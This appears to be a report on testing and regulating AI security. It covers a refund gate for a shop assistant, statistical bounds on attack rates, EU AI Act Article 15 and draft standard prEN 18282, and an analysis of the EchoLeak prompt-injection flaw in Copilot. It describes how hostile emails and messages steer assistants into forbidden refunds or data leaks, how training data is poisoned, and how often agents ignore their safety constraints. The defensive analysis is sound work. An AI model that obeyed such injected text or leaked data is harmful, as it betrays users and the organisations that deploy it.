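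Even a small rule can block legitimate work if it is cruder than the policy behind it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a gate that allowed payments only to approved recipients. Ordinary task completion fell from 100 to 80 per cent because the gate blocked a legitimate payment to a new recipient. Both models in that test already resisted all the attacks without the gate, so it could not improve on their attack success rate of zero. However, it did stop seven attempted calls that served the attacker, which suggests that the models' resistance was less complete than that rate implies.

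Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly tested code-based defences on fixed attacks too, so it is unclear whether these defences will hold up where filters did not. They ran an adaptive test of the system in *Progent* (2025), which checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do. The system cut attack success from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and a handmade adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6 per cent. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one small model and one kind of adaptive attack.

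### What to test

The shop should test the gate and the whole assistant separately, because they fail in different ways. The gate is ordinary code that gives the same answer every time, so a tester can leave out the model and send refund requests straight to the gate. The requests should cover both sides of every rule: €200.00 and €200.01, day 30 and day 31, the customer's own order and a stranger's. *Bounded Agents* (2026) uses the same idea when it simulates a model that an attacker fully controls. If the gate refuses every forbidden request, an attacker who fools the model into making one still won't get the refund.

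The people who build a gate tend to test the cases they had in mind when they built it. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026) describes a retail agent with identity and ownership checks next to the calls that change orders. The agent passed all ten of its own tests but failed two-fifths of a separate set, on parts of the policy that its own tests did not cover. Someone other than the builder should therefore write the shop's test cases directly from the policy.

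Tests of the whole assistant can reveal routes that bypass the gate. Testers hold hostile conversations with the assistant and count the forbidden refunds that reach the payment system. They should record blocked attempts separately. AgentDojo's standard scoring counts some attacks as successful even when the code stopped the action, so Palumbo and colleagues added a second measure to correct for this. At least some testers should know the design and be free to change their approach after each failure.

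Finally, the shop has to test with ordinary customers, because an assistant that refuses every refund would meet the refund requirement. For a broader plan, testers can use ETSI's *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025), which covers robustness, information security and safeguards against exploitation, among other qualities.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the testers run 300 hostile conversations and no forbidden refund goes through. This doesn't show that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

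(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

The shop can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. For *n* trials without a success, this upper bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. The shop would need about 3,000 trials without a success to lower the bound to 0.1 per cent. A single success in the original 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

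The same arithmetic applies to published tests in which no attack succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, which is consistent with an attack success rate of up to 2.3 per cent. *aiAuthZ* used 20 trials per condition, so a result of zero is consistent with a rate of up to about 14 per cent. Palumbo and colleagues' enforced policies stopped all five attacks in the file-leaking experiment, but five trials can't rule out a rate of 45 per cent.

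If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). The shop should therefore limit how many refund requests one account can make, and its tests should include attackers who keep trying.

The formula is only a guide because real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for an older model of 4.7 per cent after one attempt, 33.6 per cent after ten and 63 per cent after 100. Independent attempts at 4.7 per cent would have produced about 38 per cent after ten and 99 per cent after 100. The actual rates were probably lower because some targets were much harder than others, and repeated attempts at those kept failing. A patient attacker who learns from each failure could succeed more often than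 the formula predicts.

A test can also look larger than it is when its trials aren't independent. If the shop's 300 conversations are 30 ideas in ten wordings each, they may provide little more information than 30 independent trials, for which the bound is roughly 10 per cent. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz ran each of 50 prompts three times, which shows how much the model's answers vary but doesn't amount to 150 independent attacks.

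The most important limit is that the bound covers only attacks and settings like those tested. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that a success rate belongs to a particular test session and may not reproduce, and that the test messages must suit the application. The shop would learn little about sofa refunds from trials about banking, however many it ran, and no formula can account for attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

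### Working out the residual risk

The shop can now estimate what the remaining risk might cost. Suppose it receives 2,000 hostile messages a year, each aimed at the maximum refund of €200. With instructions alone, suppose 5 per cent succeed:

| Design | Calculation | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 2,000 × 5% × €200 | €20,000 |
| Gate, at the upper bound from the tests | 2,000 × 1% × €200 | €4,000 |
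| Gate, with human approval above €50 | 2,000 × 1% × €50 | €1,000 |

The 1 per cent is the highest rate consistent with the clean test, so the true loss from familiar attacks may be well below €4,000. The last line assumes that staff catch every forbidden refund above €50. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and a reviewer who sees only the assistant's own summary has little information for judging the refund. The calculation also assumes a fixed number of attacks. If attackers respond to the lower limit by sending four times as many messages, the expected loss returns to €4,000.

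On these figures the €50 limit saves €3,000 a year, but the approvals could cost as much. That would happen if 6,000 honest refunds a year exceeded €50 and each took an employee who costs €30 an hour one minute to approve. The better argument for the limit is that it reduces losses if the gate fails. If a programming error makes the gate approve everything, 2,000 hostile messages could cost €400,000 with the €200 limit and €100,000 with the €50 limit. The limit provides this protection only if it is enforced somewhere the error can't affect, such as in the payment provider's own settings.

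This arithmetic does not apply to the data requirement, because a leaked home address can do far more harm than a lost €200, the harm falls on the customer, and no spending limit caps it. The shop should therefore accept much less residual risk for this requirement, and restricting which records the model can receive matters more than any test result.

### The entry in the requirements record

A requirements record ties each requirement to the threat behind it and to the evidence that the shop meets it. The entry for refunds might look like this, again with invented results:

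| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | Hostile text in a message or order record leads the assistant to request a forbidden refund |
| Requirement | No message may cause a refund that policy forbids (refund policy, version 7) |
| Control | The gate checks customer, order, date, amount and payment method; a person approves refunds above €50 |
| Test | Borderline cases for every rule, sent straight to the gate; 300 hostile conversations; 200 ordinary ones |
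| Result | 12 November 2026: all gate decisions correct; no forbidden refunds in 300 (95% upper bound 1%); 188 of 200 ordinary requests completed |
| Residual risk | About €1,000 a year on current assumptions; the finance director accepted it |
| Owner | Head of payments engineering |
| Retest when | The model, system prompt, tools, gate, login system or refund policy changes, or someone reports a new kind of attack |

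The entry needs enough detail for a stranger to tell what the testers examined. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) includes an example record, written by software, with the agent's version, a hash of the policy file, the result, the owner and the times. The record also includes the language model's general name and the exact dated version that answered. The shop needs both because a supplier may start serving a newer version under the same general name, leaving the shop relying on tests of a model it no longer uses. The shop's software can compare the version in use with the one in the record and alert the owner when they differ.

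The retest field matters because small changes can break the link between a requirement and its test. Suppose the marketing department extends the return period to 60 days for Christmas and nobody tells the engineers. The gate will keep refusing refunds after day 30, and every hostile test will still pass, since the gate allows nothing that policy forbids. Only the 200 ordinary conversations would reveal the mistake, and only if someone reruns them with orders from the previous month.

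## How does EU law turn a standard into evidence of compliance?

The online shop kept its requirements record by choice, but the EU's AI Act will require similar evidence for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The shop's refund assistant is probably not high-risk, but a program that scores job applicants' CVs probably is. The main duties fall on the provider, which is the party that develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A company that builds a CV scorer only for its own recruiters is therefore also a provider.

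### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life cycle (European Commission, *Article 15*). Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 5 requires the system to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities.

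*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that unintended changes in a model's output can have adversarial or innocent causes. The same wrong answer can therefore fall under either paragraph. A model's misreading of a CV falls under paragraph 4 if a poor scan caused it, but under paragraph 5 if the applicant caused it by adding invisible characters. A provider needs separate tests for the two, because random smudges will rarely produce the worst possible input, which an attacker would deliberately look for.

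Paragraph 5 lists what the technical measures must address "where appropriate": four kinds of attack (data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or "model evasion", and confidentiality attacks) and one kind of weakness, model flaws. The list doesn't mention prompt injection, but the duty probably covers it, because the Act describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make the model err, and an instruction hidden in a CV is such an input. It is less clear whether an employee who poisons the training data counts as a "third party". A careful provider would cover insiders anyway, because the reference to data poisoning doesn't depend on who does it.

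Few of the Act's other rules for high-risk systems are this technical. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements, which four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research sorted. Only a minority directly addressed a source of risk specific to AI, while most required a process or a document, which an assessor can check far more easily than resilience.

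### From a legal duty to a presumption

The Act leaves the technical detail to standards. The Commission sends a formal request to the European standards bodies, whose experts write a draft. National standards bodies comment and vote on it, and CEN and CENELEC publish the final text. Publication alone gives the standard no special legal effect. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks the substance of the text against the Act. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity.

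If a product follows a cited standard, a regulator presumes that it meets the law unless someone shows otherwise (Help Net Security, *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment*, 2026). Suppose an authority suspects that outsiders can poison the CV scorer. If the provider followed a cited standard, the authority has to show what is wrong; otherwise, the provider has to persuade the authority that its own measures are good enough. A researcher could overturn the presumption, for example, by demonstrating a working attack that the standard's measures should have dealt with.

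The presumption also covers only the requirements that the standard covers. The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, supports Article 15(5), and an annex relates its contents to the Act's requirements. A provider that followed it fully would still have to show separately that its training data and human oversight complied with the Act.

### What a provider must show without the standard

Providers can choose whether to use a harmonised standard, but they must produce technical documentation either way. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, keeps the rule that this documentation must demonstrate compliance and give authorities the information they need to assess it. A provider that has followed a cited standard can provide much of this evidence by showing how it met each clause. If the provider has not followed one,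 Annex IV of the Act requires a detailed description of the solutions it adopted instead.

For the CV scorer, such a description would look much like the shop's record, covering the threats, measures, test results and reasons for accepting the remaining risk. The provider could cite ETSI's baseline or OWASP's checks in support, but would still have to argue that they provide "appropriate" resilience for a program that decides who gets an interview, and an authority could disagree. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified documentation form, but the required level of security is no lower.

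Another company often holds the evidence a provider needs. If another company supplies the model, the Act requires a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. This requirement is firmer than ETSI's baseline, under which developers *should* share their documentation and test findings. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

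The rules are weaker when a company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, for instance by adapting a general document-sorting product to rank applicants. The original provider must supply adequate documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A provider can therefore avoid these duties with a sentence in its terms, so a company planning such an adaptation should check those terms first.

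Some makers of regulated products may also have to undergo outside assessment if they do not apply the standard. Product law sometimes lets a manufacturer skip this assessment because it has applied harmonised standards. The amended Act allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards, or specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover *all* the requirements for high-risk AI systems.

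### Working through prEN 18282

CEN-CENELEC wrote the draft for high-risk systems, but other providers can use it. Its main clauses follow the order in which a provider would do the work. The entries for the CV scorer below are invented. They assume the program learns from records of which applicants its customers hired.

| Clause | Task | Possible entry for the CV scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Describe the circumstances and assets | Recruitment agencies enter hiring outcomes, and the model retrains on them monthly |
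| 7 | Identify vulnerabilities | Nobody checks an outcome before it enters the training data |
| 8 | Identify threats | An agency enters false outcomes to favour its own candidates |
| 9 | Determine the relevant risks | Better applicants lose interviews |
| 10 | Select and implement measures | Employers confirm each outcome |
| 11 | Verify and test | Testers add false records to a copy, retrain it and compare the scores |
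| 12 | Document the results | The file links each test to a threat, and the instructions explain who may enter outcomes |

The provider has to link vulnerabilities, threats and measures to one another, which helps an assessor spot a serious threat with no measure against it, or an expensive measure that doesn't address any threat. The draft also has a binding annex on AI-specific assets, a term that ETSI's baseline does not define.

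#### Five kinds of measure against data poisoning

CEN-CENELEC take five verbs from Article 15(5) (prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control) and apply each one to all five items on the Act's list. For data poisoning, the CV scorer's provider might *prevent* false records by accepting an outcome only when the employer confirms it. It could *detect* any that get through by looking for an agency whose candidates suddenly seem to succeed far more often than before. The draft defines detection as identifying both attempted and successful attacks, so the provider should also log the outcomes that employers refuse to confirm.

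When an alert comes in, the provider could *respond* by stopping the monthly retraining and going back to the previous model. That protects current applicants but leaves the bad records in place. To *resolve* the problem, the provider would delete those records and retrain from a version that predates them.

The provider might *control* an attack, which in the draft means only containing its consequences, by capping the influence of any one agency's records on the model. A poisoning campaign that nobody notices could then shift the scores only slightly. This is probably the most valuable of the five in practice, because developers often discover poisoned data late or never, and the cap works without detection. However, the model will also learn more slowly from a large, honest agency.

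#### Acceptance criteria

According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves its goal. Clause 11.9, on acceptance criteria for tests, is less than a page long, so it can hardly contain pass thresholds for every attack and every type of system. Providers will probably have to set most of the thresholds themselves, which is easy to do badly.

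Suppose the provider requires that poisoning 1 per cent of the training records change no more than 20 of the model's decisions on 1,000 test CVs. Testers add 100 false records to 9,900 genuine ones, retrain the model and find 12 changed decisions, so the model passes. But if only ten of the test CVs came from the cheating agency, all ten could be among the 12, and the attack would have succeeded completely. A better criterion would count changed decisions on several hundred CVs from the candidates the attacker wants to favour. The testers should also retrain once on clean data, because some decisions may change by chance.

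#### Justified alternatives

According to the draft's introduction, techniques are not equally mature or available for every kind of system. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use alternative measures if it justifies them in the technical documentation. A small firm that builds on a bought model, for example, can't inspect the supplier's training data for poisoning. It might instead test the finished model for suspicious behaviour, obtain a contractual assurance about the data, and have a person review every rejection.

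Some rule of this kind is necessary, because a standard that insisted on one technique would soon be out of date or impossible for some firms to follow. But deciding whether a different measure is a fair substitute takes the assessor much more judgement than checking whether a listed one is present. A company might also claim that a technique is "not reasonably attainable" when it is merely expensive. To justify a substitute well, the company should name the original technique, explain what prevents its use, and give test results for the substitute. If the company shows only that the original technique was costly, the assessor should reject the justification.

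### Whose risks count

Findings from prEN 18282 feed into the provider's overall risk management process rather than a separate one. Another draft, prEN 18228, covers that overall process. CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and is expressly not intended for managing risks to the organisation itself. A manager using it can't weigh the money a CV scorer saves against the harm to rejected applicants, as ISO 31000's broader concept of risk might allow.

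The two drafts don't fully align on this point. A note to the definition of cybersecurity risk in prEN 18282 refers to harm to an organisation. If a competitor copies the CV scorer's model, its owner loses money but applicants may be unharmed, so the theft could rate as serious in the cybersecurity analysis and minor in the overall one. The provider still can't ignore it, because Article 15(5) includes confidentiality attacks. The provider should record who each attack would harm, so that it doesn't treat lost revenue the same as a loss of someone's rights.

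Under prEN 18228, the draft standard on risk management, the provider judges each residual risk and then the overall residual risk, since several small risks can add up to one that is too large. Providers must set objective criteria for both judgements, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The cybersecurity draft relies on prEN 18228 for how much risk is tolerable, so the provider decides that too.

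### The 2026 enquiry

CEN and CENELEC sent prEN 18282 to their members for comment and a vote, a stage called the enquiry, on 7 May 2026. The German standards body DIN (2026) took public comments until 15 July. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have published the result. A September list on the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité still showed prEN 18282 and prEN 18228 as under development, and a related quality management standard, EN 18286, as published. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18282* gives a planned publication date of 12 January 2027 and marks the draft "Not Harmonized". The risk management draft may be further behind, since DIN (2026) did not open a German and English version for comment until 11 September, with a deadline of 11 November.

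If the enquiry on prEN 18282 succeeds, there might be no further vote. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional, temporary measure for AI standards. Under it, they skip the usual formal vote if the enquiry is positive and leave the comments for the next version. This saves time, but if they use the measure for prEN 18282, the first edition could contain faults that national experts have already pointed out. The Commission's review would then be the main chance to catch those faults before the standard gains legal effect.

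On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). This matters because the people who draft these standards will largely decide what "appropriate" cybersecurity means in practice. An applicant would also have to pay at least €149.80 to read DIN's edition of the cybersecurity draft.

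### Why the dates moved

The rules for high-risk systems were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, as the law firm Cooley reports, with six days to spare. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems in the areas the Act lists, such as employment
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI built into products that EU product law already regulates

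The European Parliament and Council gave late standards as one of the main reasons for delaying Article 15, along with late guidance and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Without standards, thousands of providers would each have had to work out what Article 15 meant, and authorities in different countries might have given them different answers. But until Article 15 applies, it does not protect applicants who are scored by insecure systems.

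The new dates are fixed, even if the standards are not ready. If CEN and CENELEC publish prEN 18282 in January 2027 as planned, less than eleven months will remain for the Commission to review and cite it and for providers of stand-alone systems to apply it. A provider that waits for the citation before starting its threat model could easily run out of time. Most of the work in the draft's clauses 6 to 9 would be useful under any final text.

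A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. This could discourage security improvements. A provider that redesigned its CV scorer to separate trusted from untrusted data might bring the whole system under the Act, while a competitor that kept a weak design would stay exempt. The Commission could reduce the problem by explaining which security changes count as significant.

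### When other cybersecurity standards count

The Cyber Resilience Act is a separate EU law on the security of hardware and software products, and manufacturers have to comply with it by the end of 2027. A new paragraph in the AI Act repeats a rule from that law. Under this rule, a high-risk AI system covered by the Cyber Resilience Act is deemed to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if the product and the manufacturer's processes meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements. This applies only to the extent that the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity covers the Article 15 requirements.

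The condition about the declaration is easy to overlook. Suppose the maker of an AI security camera declares that the camera's passwords, updates and network connections are secure. If the evidence behind the declaration doesn't cover poisoned training data or adversarial examples, the maker can't rely on it for those parts of Article 15. The rule also doesn't cover accuracy or robustness, which the maker must demonstrate separately. A company that builds a tool for scoring CVs only for its own use probably can't use this route, because it places no product on the market.

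Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are arriving only slightly earlier. The first came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. In August, Help Net Security counted 17 more in draft, for products such as password managers, smart home assistants and connected toys. The amended AI Act also requires the Commission to request further standards that would help manufacturers comply with several laws at once. These are supposed to build on standards already cited in the Official Journal, so they have to come later.

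ETSI's EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. It is a European Standard, as "EN" indicates, but a presumption also requires a citation in the Official Journal under the Act, which it lacks. A provider can still include its ETSI inventory, hashes and test reports in the technical documentation as evidence, but must explain why they are sufficient, as it would for its own method.

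### Should there be a pass mark?

Critics object that this framework doesn't define how secure a system has to be. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) find that the Act's robustness provisions set goals without parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds. They warn that general standards would leave too much to providers' interpretation and invite arbitrary choices. Their paper covers robustness as a whole, which includes resistance to adversarial inputs but not, for example, protection against the theft of training data. The objection applies at least as well to cybersecurity, where "appropriate" is equally undefined.

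The presumption of conformity makes this worse. A cited standard might let each provider decide what share of its CV scorer's decisions poisoning may change. One provider could set the limit at 2 per cent and another at 20 per cent. If both followed the standard, an authority would start by presuming that both were secure enough, so the second provider would gain legal protection by choosing a limit that was easy to meet.

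The reply is that no single figure would suit every system. Tamponi and colleagues also argue that the right test depends on the use, the data and the model. A filter that selects safe videos for children should exclude some harmless videos rather than show a harmful one. A shop looking for thieves may accept false alarms in order to miss fewer thieves. Resistance to deliberate manipulation is crucial for a self-driving car but may matter little to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus. What counts as a "small" change also differs, since testers can blur an image but have to alter characters, words or sentences in a text.

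Attacks also change faster than standards. If a standard in 2027 required a system to stop 99 per cent of a fixed set of attacks, developers would train their defences on that set, and a system could still meet the standard in 2028 while failing to stop any new attacks. Defences against prompt injection have already done well against fixed sets of attacks and then failed against new ones.

These are good reasons against one permanent threshold for all AI, but they don't rule out a threshold for a particular use that expires on a set date. Tamponi and colleagues propose roughly this division. General standards would set the terms and principles, standards for each field would identify the relevant risks and guide the choice of methods, and a collection of benchmarks and practices would be updated regularly as the technology changes. They point out that the Commission asked the standards bodies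 for sector-specific specifications where appropriate. A group of recruiters, applicants' representatives and security testers could plausibly agree on a limit for how far poisoning may shift a CV scorer's decisions, even though nobody could agree on a limit that also suited AI in cars.

Writing such standards will take years, and fuller disclosure could help sooner. Article 13 of the Act already requires the instructions for use to state the level of cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system. But readers will find it hard to compare providers' stated levels unless they know what each test involved. The final version of prEN 18282, which has a clause on instructions for use, could require those instructions to state which attacks the provider tested, how much the attacker knew, how many attempts they had, and what result counted as a pass. Employers choosing between two CV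 scorers would then see that one provider allowed 2 per cent and the other 20.

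## Do the standards cover the attacks that happen?

Providers that report which attacks they tested will have chosen many of them from standards and guidance, so an attack missing from those documents can go untested and leave the product vulnerable. Researchers have looked for such gaps by auditing the documents' wording and scoring their coverage against lists of threats.

### An audit of three frameworks

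In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) audited three documents line by line: NIST's AI risk management framework, a data protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, an EU self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. Five researchers independently recorded every passage that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written. They then rated each concern's probability and severity, and four outside experts reviewed a subset. The team identified 136 concerns and reported that NIST's framework leaves 69.23 per cent of identified risks unaddressed.

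The scoring doesn't support that headline. The formula is:

gap = (concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ all concerns) × 100

The formula does not record whether anyone has addressed a concern, and it counts every high-risk concern as unaddressed by definition. A document whose only flaw is serious would score 100 per cent, while one with fifty serious flaws and fifty trivial ones would score 50 per cent.

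The published percentages don't match the paper's own counts either:

| Document | Concerns | High or extremely high | Gap from these counts | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | 78 | 49 | 62.8% | 69.23% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63.3% | 80.00% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 60.7% | 75.00% |

The counts above come from the paper's detailed sections, as its summary table swaps the figures for NIST and ALTAI. The paper defines "high" in two slightly different ways, and the looser definition may explain the larger published figures, such as the 56.41 per cent gap that the discussion section gives for NIST. The counts above put the three documents' gaps almost equal, so they give little support to the finding that the ICO toolkit has the largest gap.

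Two other scores depend on how the team sorted its concerns. One gives each root cause, such as "under-defined process", its share of the total risk. These shares add up to 1, so their average is always 1 divided by the number of causes. ALTAI averaged 0.33 and the other documents 0.25 only because ALTAI had three causes and they had four, yet the team reads ALTAI's higher average as a sign of concentrated weakness. ALTAI apparently lost its fourth cause when the experts rejected the one concern in it, so removing a concern made the score worse.

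The "attack vector potential index" multiplies each cause's share of the concerns by its share of the risk and adds up the results. When the two shares are similar, this is close to a sum of squares, which measures concentration. Of ALTAI's 28 concerns, 19 came from one cause, 5 from another and 4 from a third:

(19/28)² + (5/28)² + (4/28)² ≈ 0.51

This matches the published value, even though the calculation ignores the risk ratings. The same shortcut also reproduces the paper's values for NIST (0.29) and the ICO (0.30). The index therefore measures how evenly the concerns are spread across causes, and does not depend on how an attacker might get in.

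The audit's qualitative finding is better supported. The researchers agreed closely on what counted as a concern (0.84 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and phrases they criticised, such as "acceptable limits" and "regular tracking", are too vague to guide an engineer. But agreement between readers doesn't show that the wording leads to breaches. Several of the audit's example incidents, including a fatal self-driving car crash and an unfair exam-grading algorithm, weren't attacks. Madhavan and colleagues also accept that none of the three documents was written mainly as a security standard. They did the audit between May 2023 and May 2024, too early to cover ETSI's standard, ISO/IEC 27090 or OWASP's checks. The abstract of their July 2025 revision repeats the headline figures.

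### Scoring frameworks against a list of threats

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, started from threats, which addresses coverage more directly. They used a generative model to find about 1,700 candidate threats in a long technical description of multi-agent systems, and one certified professional reviewed the candidates. The team organised the risks into 193 threats in nine categories and scored 16 frameworks against each threat on a three-point scale.

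OWASP's guidance on agent security scored highest, with 65.3 per cent coverage. Unpredictable behaviour and data leakage were the least covered categories, and five threats did not appear in any framework. The coverage percentage can mislead because the scale probably runs from 1 to 3, so a framework that covered nothing would still score 33 per cent. On that scale, 65.3 per cent is an average score of about 1.96, just under the 2 that the researchers treat as the minimum to expect.

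The list is also biased against the NIST documents, because the researchers told the model to leave out risks that NIST's publications already describe. That is a sensible way to find new threats, but it means the list can't fairly be used to judge NIST's own work.

Some of the threats are still useful because they are concrete. For example, an approval screen might say "Update customer record" when the agent is about to change a production database directly. Or an attacker might submit a request late on a Friday because it will go ahead automatically if nobody responds within two hours. If companies rely on human oversight to control a risk, ETSI requires them to "design, develop, verify and maintain" technical measures for it. That covers both cases in principle, but a company could verify that the approval button works without checking what happens when nobody presses it.

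### EchoLeak

A documented flaw tests the standards better than a generated list does. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails, files and chats. An outsider only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, confidential company data could reach the outsider without the employee clicking on anything.

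According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), Aim reported the flaw privately, Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's vulnerability database, lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10.

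The attack crossed the boundary between text from outside the company and information inside it. Copilot was built to follow the employee's permissions, so it could legitimately read both the email and the confidential files. The mistake was letting a stranger's text influence what the assistant did with those files. In TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, Aim's researchers argue that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to "relate to privileged data".

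Reddy and Gujral write that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical before EchoLeak. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, disagrees, pointing out that people had already found similar flaws in a dozen products. He argues that the danger arises whenever a system combines private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out. If he is right, the designers of such assistants could have known about the risk before EchoLeak.

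### Could a company have complied and still been exposed?

ETSI's specification came out in April 2025, while the flaw was still open, so whether it would have prevented EchoLeak is a hypothetical question. But the developer of a similar assistant could have met most of the relevant provisions without fixing the flaw. The table also includes a control from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue that Reddy and Gujral link to the flaw.

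| Provision or control | What the developer could show | Why the flaw could remain |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI: grant only necessary permissions | The assistant needs email and files to answer questions about them | Each permission is reasonable, and the harm comes from combining the two sources |
| ETSI: check and sanitise inputs | A filter looks for injected instructions | The filter can miss some |
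| ETSI: test as part of a security assessment | A test report | ETSI doesn't specify this test |
| ETSI (recommended): check that outputs don't give operators or end-users unintended influence | Tests with ordinary accounts | The attacker is neither an operator nor an end-user |
| NIST AC-4: enforce rules on information flow | Limits on which outside addresses the software may contact | The rules may not cover outside text that steers internal data |

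ETSI's recommendation on outputs shows the gap most clearly. It is meant to stop a customer who probes a model to learn its secrets or gain control of it, but in EchoLeak the user was the victim and the attacker had no account.

ETSI requires systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". A successful attack is good evidence that a system doesn't meet this requirement, but the developer could not have learned from that wording beforehand what to change.

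Copilot had a filter for hostile text, a filter for outgoing links and a limit on outside connections. An assessor who examined them one at a time would have found that each worked, but Aim's researchers got past all three. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) argues more generally that standards define what to control, but how the controls combine must still be settled in the running system.

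Businesses that used Copilot had even less chance of finding the problem. They could have trained their staff, kept logs and written an incident plan as ETSI requires, but they couldn't repair Microsoft's software. A cautious customer might have asked for a setting that kept outside email away from internal files. Microsoft's patches reportedly added options like this, but they make the assistant somewhat less useful because it may then leave out an email that matters.

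Some provisions would have helped. ETSI requires developers to publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities and to provide security updates where possible, though neither duty is specific to AI. Private reporting and a central fix protected Copilot's customers, even though the fix took about four months.

A more useful requirement for the designers would have been that no text from outside the company may cause internal data to leave it. A tester could put an invented secret in a file, send the assistant hostile emails and check whether the secret left the company. Passing this test wouldn't prove the system safe, but to meet the requirement the designers would have had to consider the three safeguards together.

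### What ETSI gave up for speed

Standards take much longer to produce than patches. ISO/IEC began work on 27090 in 2022. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090* (2025) shows that a draft was open for public comment until 9 July 2025, four weeks after EchoLeak became public. According to *AI security standard at FDIS*, the text had reached its final draft by February 2026, a stage at which ISO normally allows only editorial changes. The standard was published in October, so its advice was probably about eight months old when it came out.

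ETSI took eight months to go from its technical specification to a European Standard. It saved time by starting from the UK's code of practice, so those eight months cover only the last part of the work.

ETSI also saved time by setting no pass marks and leaving the assessment method to a separate document. Some of the standard's sources were already out of date when ETSI adopted it in December 2025. It cites the 2023 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy, although the 2025 edition was available, and none of the references that carry a date is later than 2024.

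ISO/IEC's document is more up to date than ETSI's on prompt injection, which none of ETSI's provisions names. ISO/IEC's drafting took longer, which gave its experts time to add an attack that few people were discussing in 2022.

ISO's process also aims for agreement among many countries. *AI security standard 27090*, a commentary from the same website as the ISO27001security summary, puts the normal timescale at three years or more. It expresses hope that the wait will bring benefits, since the best standards win wide acceptance, stabilise markets and improve with each edition. But it also argues that at least some of what the standard's text leaves out was predictable in 2022.

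The biggest change during those years was the spread of agents. In 2022 a typical language model produced text, and a person decided what to do with it. Agents can now remember earlier sessions, run code and use other software. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act and NIST's risk framework predate the widespread use of such systems. The survey also cites research in which leading models followed safety constraints in fewer than 60 per cent of agent tasks when they had tools, much less often than without them.

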